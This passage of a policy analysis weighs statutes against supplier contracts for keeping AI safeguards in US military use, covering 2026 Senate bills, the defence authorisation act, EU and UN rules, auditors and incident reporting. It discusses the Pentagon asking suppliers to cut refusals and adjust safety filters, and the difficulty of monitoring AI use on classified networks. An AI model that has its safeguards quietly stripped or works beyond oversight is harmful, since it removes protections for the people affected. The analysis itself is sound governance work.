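The DoD's argument is strongest in the first three rows. A good military test can reveal more about how a model performs on a real mission than a supplier's general warning can, and military logs can identify the user and the operation. Where these controls work, the DoD can reasonably ask a supplier to relax the corresponding guardrail. GAO's findings suggest that the DoD should have to show that the controls work for each system, because they do not always exist.

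Legal review cannot replace a supplier's ban on lawful uses. A lawyer who approves the analysis of purchased location data because no statute forbids it has done the job correctly. Human control has a similar weakness when senior leaders give the order. The inspector general's review shows that the DoD can criticise itself, but the review described failures after they happened and could not block a request.

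The 2026 memorandum weakens the supplier's controls, which makes the military's own more important. According to Nguyen, it bars companies from disabling, degrading or materially modifying a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. This keeps the model stable for troops, but it could also prevent a supplier that discovers misuse from tightening a filter unless the department responsible for the misuse agrees.

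## Would legislation preserve safeguards better than contracts?

A statute would preserve some safeguards better than a contract because it would bind the DoD whichever company it buys from, and the department could not negotiate it away. How much it would preserve depends on what Congress includes. None of the 2026 bills to limit military AI appears to have become law by early December. The text most likely to pass permits autonomous weapons, which Anthropic refused to supply, and is less specific about surveillance than competing bills.

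### What a statute adds

Rozenshtein argues that only legislation creates limits that survive a change of supplier or president. When the DoD changed suppliers, Anthropic's two limits did not carry over to OpenAI's models, which supports his point about suppliers. A law against tracking Americans through purchased data would have applied to both companies' models without either company having to ask for it.

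A new law would also tighten existing contracts without renegotiation, because each new prohibition narrows what an "any lawful use" clause permits. OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons applies only where other rules require human control, so it would start to restrict the DoD if Congress passed such a requirement. The same law would govern the DoD's use of Grok, whatever xAI's secret contract allows.

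The DoD can rewrite its own policy much more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. Under Secretary Emil Michael told a Senate hearing in May that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He expected the policy to change more often than in the past, and mentioned both lessons from Iran and the development of space-based interceptors, which might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. These are good reasons to keep rules flexible, but rules that are easy to change do little to restrain a future secretary who dislikes them.

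A statute that weakens safeguards would also last. Rozenshtein notes that Congress could forbid companies to build certain features into the AI they sell to the government, as well as require others. Such a law could ban some of the refusals that suppliers train into their models, and no company could restore them through negotiation.

### Three Senate bills

Three Democratic senators introduced bills within a week in June. Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, Mark Kelly the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* and Adam Schiff the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. All three bills went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which wrote its own text using parts of some of the proposals.

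| Text | Weapons and targeting | Nuclear weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand | Senior written approval, including for AI that recommends targets | No AI in nuclear targeting | Senior approval before AI is used for certain analysis of individuals at home |
| Kelly | Independent certification of weapons that attack without supervision | No specific rule | No specific rule |
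| Schiff | Two senior reviews and a named accountable commander | A person stays in the president's chain of decision | No location tracking without a warrant or similar authority |
| Senate committee | Existing DoD review becomes law, with more detailed standards | No AI in the decision to launch | Less specific than the other Democratic proposals |

Gillibrand's bill would close most of the gap that lets the DoD use a targeting model without senior review. An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior would have to confirm in writing that the DoD had tested the system, completed a legal review, recorded known failures and arranged monitoring. The department would also have to describe the main safeguards to the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed that category of AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. If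 these rules had applied before the war in Iran, a named official would have had to approve Claude's reported use in proposing targets.

Schiff's bill has much stricter wording on surveillance than OpenAI's contract. It would prohibit using AI with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of tracking where anyone in the US has been, including through data from brokers, unless a court order or other legal requirement allows it. OpenAI's contract covers only intentional surveillance, so it may allow an analyst to collect data on bystanders' movements while tracing someone else. Schiff's bill would probably prohibit that search because one outcome would be tracking the bystanders.

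However, the bill's wording may be too broad. It would also ban using AI to infer any individual's religion, ethnicity or political identity. Taken literally, that would stop an analyst from using a model to work out which faction a foreign militia leader supports. Another clause would ban AI from inferring emotions, "including the support of the health of consenting personnel", where the drafters may have meant "excluding". A company could correct a drafting error in its usage policy the same day, but once the bill became law, Congress would have to pass an amendment to correct one.

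Kelly's bill has the opposite problem. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to certify a weapon that attacks without human supervision before the DoD could field it, and testers would have to check it again after a significant software update. But its design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and those on supervision, intervention and manual control apply only when "appropriate given system design". The DoD could design a weapon that leaves an operator no time to intervene and then argue that intervention was not appropriate to the design.

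The incident database in Kelly's bill, modelled on aviation safety reporting, may be the bill's most useful part for settling factual disputes. Staff would have to report cases where an AI system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked the target. Such records would show how often officers catch a model's mistakes, which outsiders can't tell from the official accounts of the Iran campaign.

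### The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027

Congress normally passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set defence policy. The fiscal 2026 act already contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to LawAI. Many are meant to speed up adoption. Others require the DoD to create a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard framework for assessing the models it uses, so the department writes its own standards.

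The 2027 bill, which the Senate committee finished drafting on 10 June, would go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes substantial portions of Kelly's. The draft would turn the review process in Directive 3000.09 into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the DoD would have to keep records of how it selects targets. AI could not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, although it could still help choose nuclear targets.

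The same draft directs the DoD to "maximize uses" of these technologies and, Breaking Defense (2026) reports, to prepare for AI agents "at scale and speed". Unlike Anthropic, the committee would allow fully autonomous weapons after review. The committee's choice has more democratic authority than Anthropic's. If it became law, a company that kept a stricter limit would find it harder to argue that it was only filling a gap left by Congress.

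The House version has a different emphasis. Its AI sections include a framework for deploying new models rapidly and an update of the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, according to the House Armed Services Committee. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the bill would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Since both versions include incident reporting in some form, it probably has a better chance of surviving the negotiations than stricter limits on use.

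The defense policy bill stalled for reasons unrelated to AI. Senate Democrats blocked debate on 14 July because they opposed the administration's handling of the war in Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House narrowly passed its version on 22 July, but its debate rules attached a disputed voter identification bill (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). By contrast, OpenAI and the DoD added their surveillance language within days of the public backlash.

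Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that committee staff were still negotiating a compromise. Congress does not appear to have passed a final act by early December, and both bills expire if it doesn't finish by 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so much of his text could return next year. President Trump could still veto a stricter version if Congress passed it.

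### Who would enforce a statute?

Usually only the supplier can enforce a limit in its contract, while inspectors general, congressional committees and sometimes courts can help enforce a statute. A statute also gives people inside the military much stronger grounds for refusing an order they know breaks it. If an order breaks OpenAI's contract, an analyst has little ground for refusing it, because the order may still be lawful.

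Whoever enforces a law still has to discover the violation. On a classified network, a statute against mass surveillance could be as hard to monitor as Anthropic's usage policy was. Courts offer limited help, because people often can't prove that a secret programme affected them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs, who included lawyers and journalists, could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or was certain to do so. Kelly's bill also creates no right to sue.

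Oversight also costs money. The Senate text would give more work to the DoD's independent testing office, but the department cut the office's proposed budget by two-thirds this year. Unless Congress restores the money, a legal duty to test autonomous weapons may produce hurried or superficial tests.

Congressional oversight will probably increase in January. Representative Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants to examine contracts with private companies, Greenberg Traurig reports. But on 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that summarises other news reports, says contractors may have to withhold information the White House considers privileged. Those that don't comply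 could lose their contracts.

The White House says the order protects executive privilege, while Representative Jamie Raskin calls it "blatantly unlawful". A company that depends on federal work may be reluctant to answer Congress until the courts rule, even if they eventually agree with Raskin.

### Defence exceptions in Europe and at the UN

The EU AI Act, though broad, excludes systems built or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. If a company also sells a model to the public, the act still covers the model's civilian uses, but it would not cover a separate version built only for an army, as a European equivalent of Claude Gov might be. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so each could still pass its own law on military AI.

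International rules are further away. On 21 November the 128 countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. According to Banner and Backbone, they chose that word because some governments rejected "negotiate", and the instrument may not be legally binding. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, but the convention requires consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

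The US had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument. It argued that governments can update voluntary rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would create different rules for countries that ratify it and those that don't. These are real drawbacks of treaties, but a voluntary rule gives other countries little assurance that a government will follow it in a war. Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover domestic surveillance, and might not cover a language model that only proposes targets to an officer.

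Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how much involvement is enough or how anyone would check. An officer who approves a hundred targets in a few minutes might comply with the agreement's wording.

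### Standard clauses, auditors and mandatory reports

Standard contract clauses could give every supplier's contract the same safeguards faster than a new statute could. OpenAI has asked the DoD to offer its terms to all AI companies, and a lawyer writing for the Lieber Institute wants contracts to require repeated legal reviews. If OpenAI's terms had been standard in April, Google's contract would have used "shall not" for domestic surveillance instead of the weaker "should not" it reportedly contains. However, a standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation would not have covered the July 2025 awards, because the regulation does not apply to those agreements. Gillibrand's bill avoids this problem by covering any contract "or other agreement" to provide AI to the DoD.

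Standard clauses can also remove safeguards. The General Services Administration drafted a clause that would extend "any lawful" use to civilian agencies, and had revised it by August. Tillipman criticised the revised version for leaving its most important phrase undefined. The clause would not have changed the DoD's contracts, but a supplier with Anthropic's two limits would have had to give them up or lose access to another government market. Because an agency can revise its own clauses without an act of Congress, a later administration could fairly quickly reverse either this clause or one that protected safeguards.

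Ryan's proposal for review bodies with security clearances would address a different problem, the lack of independent evidence. Auditors could have checked whether OpenAI's classifiers block requests on classified networks and which filters Google changed after April. They would need access to the DoD's records as well as the companies', and the department could refuse unless a contract or statute gave them that right. They would also have to report to someone outside the DoD to act as a check on its leaders.

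Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require thorough verification of AI systems before the government awards a contract, according to Axios. It also proposes a "five-second rule" to give people time to control AI weapons. A few seconds might be enough for an operator to stop a weapon about to hit a friendly aircraft, but not for an officer to check whether a building on a target list is a hospital, so the rule would have added little protection to the reported use of Claude in Iran.

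In October Gillibrand and the Republican senator Jim Banks proposed requiring AI contractors with DoD deals worth at least $100 million to report problems with their systems. In *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, Vincent (2026) explains that companies would have 72 hours to report national security incidents such as the theft of a model. They would have seven days to report worrying behaviour once they found it was material, and would have to recertify their information at least every 90 days. These reports could warn the DoD about faults that a supplier finds while serving commercial customers. Whether the bill would cover the July 2025 awards might depend on whether the regulations count the awards' $200 million ceilings or the money spent.

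These reports go to the DoD, so they would not reveal what the department had asked a company to change. Gillibrand's June bill counts "unauthorized alteration" of safety filters as an incident, but a change the DoD requests is presumably authorised. Under either reporting rule, Congress might not have learned that the department wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, or that Google had agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request.

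Congress could fill this gap by requiring the DoD to notify the armed services committees, in a classified report if necessary, whenever it asks a supplier to weaken a guardrail. The department could still get a model that answers a medic's questions about nerve agents, but it would have to tell people outside its chain of command which refusals it had removed and who had tested the altered model.
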